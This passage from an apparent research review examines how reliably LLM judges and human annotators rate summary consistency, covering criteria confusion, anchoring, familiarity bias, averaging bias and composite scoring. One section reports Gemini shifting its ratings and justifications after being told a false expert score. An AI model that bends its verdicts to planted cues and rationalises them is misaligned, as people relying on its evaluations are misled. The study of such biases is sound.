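Word overlap probably works here because the texts are short and the typical error adds information that isn't in the description. Another highlight in the study mentions views across the Hudson River to New Jersey, and if the hotel is in Dubai, its description won't include those place names. But word overlap would miss a highlight that contradicted the description using the same words. It also favours copying, as the older scorers do.

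Schmidtová and colleagues tested LLMs on a different task, marking the exact words that contain an error in 496 highlights. The LLMs therefore have no matching correlation, and the word-counting result does not show that this method beats an LLM judge. The LLMs did badly on the marking task. For hotels with longer descriptions, two groups of human annotators marked 176 and 154 errors, while GPT-4o marked 258 and Gemma 3 marked 85. OpenAI's o3-mini marked very few, though most of those were right. Asking the models to be more lenient made them mark more errors.

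G-Eval's correlation of 0.507 with human consistency ratings looks good on SummEval because ROUGE-1 reaches only 0.16 there. On the hotel highlights, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 would do worse than simply measuring word overlap. Anyone using a judge on a new kind of text therefore needs human ratings of that text and a simple baseline to compare with the judge.

### How far people agree with each other

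All these comparisons treat human ratings as correct, but people also make mistakes and disagree. Schmidtová and colleagues paid almost £800 for their word-level annotations, ran three pilot studies and offered a bonus for careful work. Yet only 24 per cent of the annotators passed checks containing obvious errors, although Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed. The company's own experts reviewed a sample of the marked words and found no error in slightly more than half. Many annotators seem to have marked anything they couldn't quickly find in the description.

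Two groups of annotators marking the same highlights agreed little on the exact words, with an F1 of 0.20 for the longer descriptions. GPT-4o agreed less with the first group, with an F1 of 0.09, but even a perfect judge would not have scored well against either group.

Experts agree more closely, though not immediately. Most of FaithBench's 11 annotators specialised in hallucination detection. They first labelled the summaries alone and then discussed their disagreements. After the first round, Krippendorff's alpha was as low as 0 in some cases. After the second, it was 0.749 for telling clear, unwanted hallucinations from consistent summaries, and 0.582 when questionable cases were included as a third category. The final labels therefore depend a good deal on the discussion, and a judge that disagrees with them on a borderline summary may match an annotator's initial label.

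SummEval's experts agreed with each other fairly well, with a kappa of 0.713 according to Shen and colleagues. Their ratings are probably more reliable for testing an LLM judge than crowd workers' ratings.

### Human labels that overlook single errors

Disagreement between annotators adds noise, but a habit that most of them share would be harder to notice because they would agree with each other. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) argue in *Averaging Bias* that there is such a habit. Most datasets of human consistency labels give each summary one label, and by the usual definition a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary inconsistent. They suspected that annotators instead pass a summary when most of it is right.

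The three-sentence summary of the Eiffel Tower article gets the closure and the school visit right but wrongly says that ticket holders will not get their money back. If each supported sentence scores 1 and each unsupported one scores 0, the strict rule takes the lowest value, which is 0. The average is 0.67, and a reader with a generally good impression might well pass the summary.

Zhang and colleagues had five open LLMs judge every sentence in four datasets. For each summary, they calculated the lowest and average sentence scores and checked which correlated better with the human label. The table gives the results for Qwen3 32B, the most accurate of the five judges. Zhang and colleagues split AggreFact, a collection of labelled summaries, into its CNN/DailyMail part and the rest. People had labelled some summaries consistent even though all five LLMs had flagged at least one sentence.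 The last two columns give the share of such summaries among those labelled consistent, and how many of the flagged sentences in a sample a person confirmed as errors.

| Dataset | Lowest value | Average | Labelled consistent but flagged by all five | Errors confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, CNN/DailyMail | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact, other sources | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
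| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

On HaluEval and the second part of AggreFact, the average matched the human labels better for all five judges. On the other two datasets, it matched them better for three of the five, and the gaps were small.

Errors by the LLM judges do not seem to explain this pattern. One false alarm turns the lowest value into 0 but lowers the average only slightly, so an inaccurate judge could produce the same pattern even if people had followed the strict rule. Zhang and colleagues calculated how often a judge would have to be wrong about individual sentences for this to happen. The threshold was 17.5 per cent of sentences for the CNN/DailyMail part of AggreFact and 32.2 per cent for the other part, and no realistic error rate would be enough on the remaining two datasets. They then had a person label 492 sentences,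 and all five judges had error rates below the thresholds.

HaluEval is weaker evidence than its 20,000 summaries suggest. Zhang and colleagues treat its labels as human judgements, but many of the summaries labelled consistent are CNN/DailyMail reference summaries, where leftover website text was a common type of confirmed error. The label may therefore record where a summary came from rather than what a reader concluded after checking it. That leaves the second part of AggreFact as the clearest case, but it has 644 summaries, and the human checks were small too.

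The bias may also affect how people label single sentences. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on two datasets with human labels for each sentence, using LLM verdicts on the separate claims within each sentence. For every judge and dataset, the average verdict again matched the human labels better than the lowest one. If sentence labels do have this bias, claim-level checkers that use them as ground truth would be lenient in the same way.

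This affects how researchers should rank judges. A 1-to-5 rating allows partial credit, so it suits labels that people gave on a general impression. A strict checker that fails the Eiffel Tower summary over the refunds has found a real error, but the comparison with human labels counts this as a mistake if the annotator passed the summary.

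## Whether the judge keeps consistency apart from overall quality

A consistency rating can agree fairly well with human ratings without measuring consistency separately from overall quality. Good summarisers usually write summaries that are both accurate and readable, so a judge that rewarded only good prose would often give the right consistency rating for the wrong reason. If better prose raises the consistency rating, or one high rating raises the next, two scores that rise together may reflect a single improvement. And if the overall rating depends little on factual errors, it can fall while a summariser becomes more accurate, and the fall is then little evidence of how much quality is lost by improving accuracy.

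### Ratings given in one answer

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate SummEval summaries from 1 to 10 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order. They asked for all four ratings at once, which is the cheapest way to get them. The Pearson correlation between the coherence and consistency ratings was 0.979 for GPT-4 and 0.315 for the human experts. Squaring the correlations shows that coherence accounts for about 96 per cent of the variance in GPT-4's consistency ratings, against 10 per cent for the experts. GPT-4's consistency ratings therefore added almost no information to its coherence ratings.

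Stureborg and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen. The first rating is part of the input when the LLM writes the second. The correlation alone cannot show how much anchoring contributes, because a judge that confuses the two qualities would give similar ratings even in separate prompts.

Stureborg and colleagues ran a second experiment to isolate the effect of order, in which GPT-3.5 rated coherence first, second, third or fourth among the four qualities. The Kendall correlation between its coherence ratings and the experts' was 0.400, 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368 in those positions. The drop for later ratings is small and uneven, so anchoring is probably only part of the explanation. Stureborg and colleagues advise asking for one quality per run, as the original G-Eval does. The results give more reason to doubt the gains in BRIDO's other three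 ratings, which its judge gave in the same answer as consistency.

They also removed the article from GPT-3.5's prompt, so it could no longer check the summary against its source. The Kendall correlation for consistency fell by only a third, from 0.250 to 0.167, while the correlation for relevance fell from 0.330 to 0.183. GPT-3.5 must have based part of its consistency rating on the summary alone. That is not always a mistake, since garbled sentences and implausible claims are warning signs of hallucination. But it means a summarization method could raise its consistency rating just by polishing the prose.

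Without the article, the correlation for fluency also fell, from 0.237 to 0.212, so Stureborg and colleagues recommend keeping the article in the prompt for every quality. Haldar and colleagues omit it when scoring fluency. Leaving it out may match human ratings slightly less well, but it suits a researcher who wants to know whether fluency and consistency changed separately.

### A preference for predictable text

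Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. It is low when the model assigns a high probability to each word. Stureborg and colleagues used a GPT-3 model to calculate the perplexity of the SummEval summaries, then averaged it for each rating. The table compares summaries rated 2 with summaries rated 5.

| Quality | GPT-4, rated 2 | GPT-4, rated 5 | Experts, rated 2 | Experts, rated 5 |
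|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Consistency | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |

GPT-4 and the experts both rated more predictable summaries higher, but the tendency was stronger in GPT-4. Stureborg and colleagues call this familiarity bias. It is clearest for coherence, where the gap in predictability between low-rated and high-rated summaries is 2.81 for GPT-4 and only 0.44 for the experts. For consistency the gaps are 1.55 and 0.99, and for fluency they are nearly equal, at 1.44 and 1.32. The bias is therefore weakest for consistency and fluency, the two qualities that matter most here, though it is still visible for consistency.

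LLMs tend to write text to which other LLMs assign high probability, which may help explain why G-Eval tends to score machine-written summaries higher than human-written ones. This could also distort comparisons between summarisers, because a method that makes a model's wording more like a typical LLM's may raise its consistency scores even if its summaries contain the same errors.

Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz (2025), in *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT*, looked for other measurable features that track SummEval ratings, but only for relevance and coherence. The feature that correlated best with both human and GPT ratings was conditional perplexity, which measures how predictable the summary is to a small language model given the article. Entropy and ordinary perplexity came next, followed by counts of words, syllables and difficult words. They calculated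 entropy and ordinary perplexity from simple word frequencies, so both tend to rise with summary length.

The human ratings distinguished relevance from coherence more clearly than the GPT ratings did. Features of individual words mattered most for people's relevance ratings, while readability formulas based on whole sentences mattered for coherence. In the GPT ratings, the word-based features were about equally important for both. These correlations do not prove that a judge uses the features. When Sadeghi and colleagues told GPT-4.1 mini in the prompt which features track human ratings, its Pearson correlation with the experts rose from 0.26 to 0.32 for coherence and stayed at 0.34 for relevance.

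### Favoured numbers

LLM judges also give some scores more often than others. Stureborg and colleagues collected 64,000 ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a scale of 1 to 100. Most fell between 70 and 100, and almost none fell below 60. Scores such as 90 and 95 were far more common than nearby ones like 92.

Small differences in ratings are unreliable when a judge rounds to its favourite scores. If a method improves a summary that deserves 92 to one that deserves 93, the rating could jump from 90 to 95 or not move at all. Rounding also makes different qualities look alike, because two unrelated faults can both lead to a 90.

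On SummEval, GPT-4's average Kendall correlation was highest on a 1-to-10 scale, at 0.428, compared with 0.383 on 1 to 100 and 0.339 on 1 to 5. These figures come from single answers at a temperature of 0. Averaging ten answers on the 1-to-5 scale, much as G-Eval does, raised its correlation to 0.397. For consistency alone, the correlation was 0.433 on the 1-to-10 scale and 0.362 on the 1-to-5 scale.

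### Planting one kind of error

A correlation between two ratings cannot show whether the judge confuses the two qualities or whether they really go together. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, avoided this problem by changing one quality at a time. They took 1,000 good texts, 400 of them summaries of news articles or chats, and made 18 damaged versions of each, every version with one kind of fault, such as misspellings, sentences in the wrong order or a false fact. An LLM then rated every version from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, writing an analysis before each rating. An ideal judge would lower its ratings only on the criteria that the fault affects.

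In one original summary, Josh wants to buy a tablet, Brian thinks other brands are better than Apple, and Josh will call Brian after work. In the version with conflicting facts, Brian calls Apple the best brand. In one version with unsupported details, Brian has extensive experience reviewing gadgets and Josh will call around 6 pm. Both versions are grammatical.

The table shows how far the average rating fell after six of the changes. The first four columns of numbers are for GPT-3.5 and the last is for GPT-4. Hu and colleagues call consistency "faithfulness".

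| Change | Fluency | Coherence | Consistency | Overall | Overall (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 3.27 | 1.16 | 0.69 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| Words in the wrong order | 2.97 | 1.74 | 0.80 | 1.88 | 2.35 |
| Wrong people or things | 1.97 | 1.91 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.94 |
| Conflicting facts | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.49 | 3.09 | 3.54 |
| Unsupported details | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.39 | 1.22 |
| Unsupported continuation | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.82 |

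Contradictions reduced every rating. They lowered the consistency rating by 3.49 points and the fluency rating by 2.80, although the sentences were as fluent as before. A method that removes contradictions would therefore raise the fluency and coherence ratings without improving the prose, and a paper describing it could report gains on every rating. Misspellings lowered the fluency rating by 3.27 points and the consistency rating by 0.69, so cleaner prose would also raise the consistency rating, but by much less.

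By contrast, unsupported additions had little effect on fluency and coherence ratings, which is correct, but they also barely lowered the consistency rating. An invented sentence at the end of a text lowered it by only 0.19 points. GPT-3.5 caught more of these hallucinations when Hu and colleagues asked it specifically whether the text contained information that the source does not mention. The same sentence then lowered the rating by 1.01 points.

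GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at noticing the intended faults but worse at ignoring them when they were irrelevant, especially grammatical errors and contradictions. Prometheus, an open model trained as a judge, hardly distinguished the criteria. Hu and colleagues found that rewriting the definitions in more or less detail changed little, and the confusion remained even when they left the criterion blank. Telling the judge to use only the stated criterion brought slight and unstable improvements. They also tried having the judge list the relevant faults first or check its rating afterwards, but no method had a generally significant effect.

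People can make these distinctions. Forty annotators compared original and damaged versions, and with detailed definitions their verdicts matched the expected pattern in 94 per cent of cases. Their task was easier because they saw both versions side by side and only had to decide which was better. The check also covered only four original texts. The LLM results come from 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the effect may be larger or smaller for a current judge. Anyone can repeat the test on a small scale by planting a false fact in 50 summaries and seeing whether the fluency rating changes.

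### How an error reaches the rating

*Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) examines what happens inside two open models trained as judges, Themis (based on Llama 3 8B) and a later version of Prometheus (based on Mistral 7B). Vasava and Jiang had GPT-4o plant a single error in each of many CNN/DailyMail summaries. Four kinds of error damaged the language (a wrong preposition, a wrong tense, a misspelling and a change of order) and four damaged the facts (a wrong name, a wrong number or date, a pronoun that refers to the wrong person, and a reversed meaning).

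Their main tool was activation patching. The judge first rates the clean summary and the damaged one, and the program stores the intermediate results from the clean run. It then runs the damaged summary again but replaces one intermediate result with its clean counterpart. The effect is

effect = (patched rating − damaged rating) ÷ (clean rating − damaged rating)

If the clean summary scores 4.6, the damaged one 3.0 and the patched run 4.2, patching recovers 1.2 of the 1.6 points lost, an effect of 0.75. The patched part of the model then carries much of the information about the error.

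Both models process the text through 32 layers in sequence. The earliest layers register the changed word. Up to about layer 15, attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, compares the word with its surroundings or the article and passes the result to the last position in the prompt, where the rating will appear. Later layers turn that result into a number. Whatever the error, the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5 stay close to zero, then rise sharply around layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. Vasava and Jiang found the rise at the same two layers with XSum summaries.

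The judges processed language and factual errors differently in the early stages. They processed a wrong preposition over the next few words, but a wrong name or number only at the word itself. The final ratings differed too. Themis typically gave a 2 to summaries with a wrong name or a reversed meaning, a 4 to those with a wrong tense and a 3 to the rest, so a wrong number lowered the rating about as much as a misspelling. Prometheus gave a 1 for wrong names and reversed meanings and a 4 for most other errors.

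These results do not show whether the judges keep criteria apart. Each judge had one fixed prompt, and its later layers combined both families of error into one number. Both a judge that confuses criteria and a sound judge of overall quality would do that. To test for separation, one could give the judge the same damaged summary twice, once with a consistency criterion and once with a fluency criterion, and compare the paths.

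Vasava and Jiang also analysed only the pairs in which the error moved the expected rating by at least 0.05, because the formula breaks down when the clean and damaged ratings are nearly equal. About 50 to 70 per cent of the factual errors and 25 to 40 per cent of the language errors met this threshold. Roughly a third to a half of the planted factual errors therefore had almost no effect on the rating, and Vasava and Jiang do not explain why.

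### Explanations that follow the score

A judge's written explanation may be a rationalisation, justifying a score that something irrelevant determined. Chaudhary, Gupta and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence of this in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations*. They asked Google's Gemini to rate 1,520 SummEval summaries and justify each rating. They then repeated the request, adding a false statement about the rating a human expert had given. If the experts' usual rating was high, they told Gemini that the expert had given the lowest score, and vice versa.

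Only 3 per cent of the relevance ratings, 5 per cent of the coherence ratings and 6 per cent of the fluency ratings stayed the same, compared with 31 per cent of the consistency ratings. Accuracy does not explain the difference, since Gemini's agreement with the experts on consistency was worse than chance even without the false rating.

Gemini's justifications also became more negative in tone for all four qualities, as scored by a program on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). For fluency, the average tone fell from 0.01 to −0.07. Gemini gave these different reasons for identical summaries. Tone is a crude measure, however, and a lower rating naturally comes with harsher wording. The experiment cannot show whether the harsher justifications described real faults or nonexistent ones. Either way, an explanation that mentions unsupported claims is weak evidence that those claims determined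 the rating. Changing the summary and observing the score, as Hu and colleagues did, is a better test.

### What people weigh in an overall verdict

LLM judges learn partly from human preferences, so it helps to know what people reward when they give a single overall score. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) collected 900 texts, including reference answers and the output of four LLMs, for three tasks, which were summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. A separate group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The two groups supplied 4,440 annotations, including quality checks.

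Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each of the ten kinds of error lowered the overall rating. Six had an effect. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency with the input had much smaller ones. The other four showed no effect, but each occurred in under 1 per cent of texts, too rarely to estimate how much people would mind them.

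Models with nearly the same average overall rating can differ in how often their texts are inconsistent with the input. Falcon 40B had the highest overall rating, 3.79, but crowdworkers marked 8.1 per cent of its texts as inconsistent. MPT 30B was rated 3.76, and they marked 3.1 per cent of its texts as inconsistent.

People also overlooked errors in confident writing. In a second experiment with 1,500 texts, Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to sound either cautious or authoritative. The researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of texts with an inconsistency, excluding refusals.

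| Instruction to the model | Marked by crowdworkers | Found in the careful check |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| None | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Sound authoritative | 2.6 | 19.3 |

A careful check found the most inconsistencies in the authoritative texts, but crowdworkers marked the fewest in them. Across all the texts, assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. The researchers did the check themselves, knowing their own hypothesis, and covered only a subset of the texts, but the gap between their results and the crowdworkers' is too wide for small errors in the check to matter.

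Human raters also confuse criteria. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a text with one that answered a different request. Crowdworkers marked the mismatched text down as untrue and self-contradictory, although being irrelevant does not make a text either of these. Question order also affected overall ratings. People who had just checked a text for specific errors gave overall ratings that tracked nearly all of those errors more closely than other people's ratings did.

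### Three ways to form an overall score

Researchers form an overall score in three ways. In a weighted composite, they rate several qualities separately and choose how much each one counts. In a holistic rating, the judge gives one number without disclosing how it weighs each quality. In a paired comparison, the judge picks the better of two summaries, and the score is the win rate.

The weights in a composite score can determine which summary ranks higher. The longer Eiffel Tower article has six key facts. Summary A reads, "The Eiffel Tower will close on Monday and Tuesday while workers repair a lift." It is fully consistent and covers three of the key facts. Summary B adds the late opening and the cost of the repair but wrongly says that ticket holders will not get their money back. Five of its six claims are correct, and it covers five of the key facts.

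Let w be the weight on consistency and 1 − w the weight on completeness:

composite = w × consistency + (1 − w) × completeness

If consistency is the share of correct claims, B scores 0.83 on both qualities, so its composite is 0.83 whatever the weight w on consistency. A scores 1 on consistency and 0.5 on the other quality, so its composite rises with w. If consistency is a pass/fail label instead, B gets 0 for it and its composite falls as w rises.

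| Weight on consistency | Summary A | Summary B, share of claims | Summary B, pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 35% | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

If researchers measure consistency by the share of claims, A overtakes B once consistency counts for more than two thirds of the score. With the pass/fail label, A overtakes B at a little over a quarter. At a weight of 35 per cent, B therefore wins under the first measure and A under the second. Readers can redo this calculation with their own weights if a paper publishes the separate scores.

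A holistic rating hides how much weight the judge gives each aspect of quality, and those weights may be odd. In Hu and colleagues' test, misspellings lowered GPT-4's overall rating by 2.64 points, more than twice as much as either kind of unsupported addition (1.22 and 0.82), even though their detailed definition of overall quality asks whether the source supports all the information. Current LLMs rarely misspell words, so the weight on spelling will seldom decide a comparison, but they often invent details. A method that removed invented details might gain little in a holistic rating and could easily lose more by leaving out something the judge rates highly. Contradictions lowered GPT-4's overall rating by between 1.93 and 3.54 points, so the value of a holistic rating as a measure of quality depends on which kind of hallucination the method reduces.

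Win rates don't show the weights either, and they also discard the size of each difference. Suppose a new summariser beats the old one on 60 of 100 articles, each time by 0.2 points for a little extra detail, and loses on the other 40 by a full point because of a serious error. Its win rate is 60 per cent, but its average score is 0.28 points lower. The result also depends on the prompt. The one that Ye and colleagues used emphasises coverage and would favour summary B over summary A.

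*An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (Janakiraman and Ghoraani, 2025) compares 17 LLMs on seven datasets using a composite score. The weights are 35 per cent for consistency, as measured by the entailment scorer SummaC, 25 per cent for similarity of meaning to the reference summary (BERTScore), 15 per cent for shared wording with it (ROUGE), and 25 per cent for ratings by an LLM judge. The judge rates five qualities, including consistency, so consistency enters the composite twice.

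As summaries grew from 50 to 150 tokens, the average SummaC score, which measures consistency, fell from 0.486 to 0.281, while the judge's overall rating rose from 4.28 to 4.51. Janakiraman and Ghoraani describe this as a tension between accuracy and perceived quality. With both measures on a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's rating rose by only 0.06 and SummaC fell by 0.21, so the rating would need about three and a half times SummaC's weight before the longer summaries got the higher combined score. But rescaling each measure so that its lowest average became 0 and its highest became 1 would make the two changes cancel out at equal weights. A stated weight of 35 per cent therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how each measure was scaled.

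Janakiraman and Ghoraani also ranked the models in two ways that include speed and cost. One is a weighted average of each model's ranks, with 30 per cent of the weight on overall quality and another 25 per cent on consistency. It puts GPT-3.5 Turbo first and DeepSeek-V3 second. The other gives 70 per cent to quality and 30 per cent to efficiency, and puts DeepSeek-V3 first and GPT-3.5 Turbo second. DeepSeek-V3 ranks high largely because of its SummaC score of 0.68, nearly double the next best score of 0.35. Some of that lead could come from copying the source text more closely.
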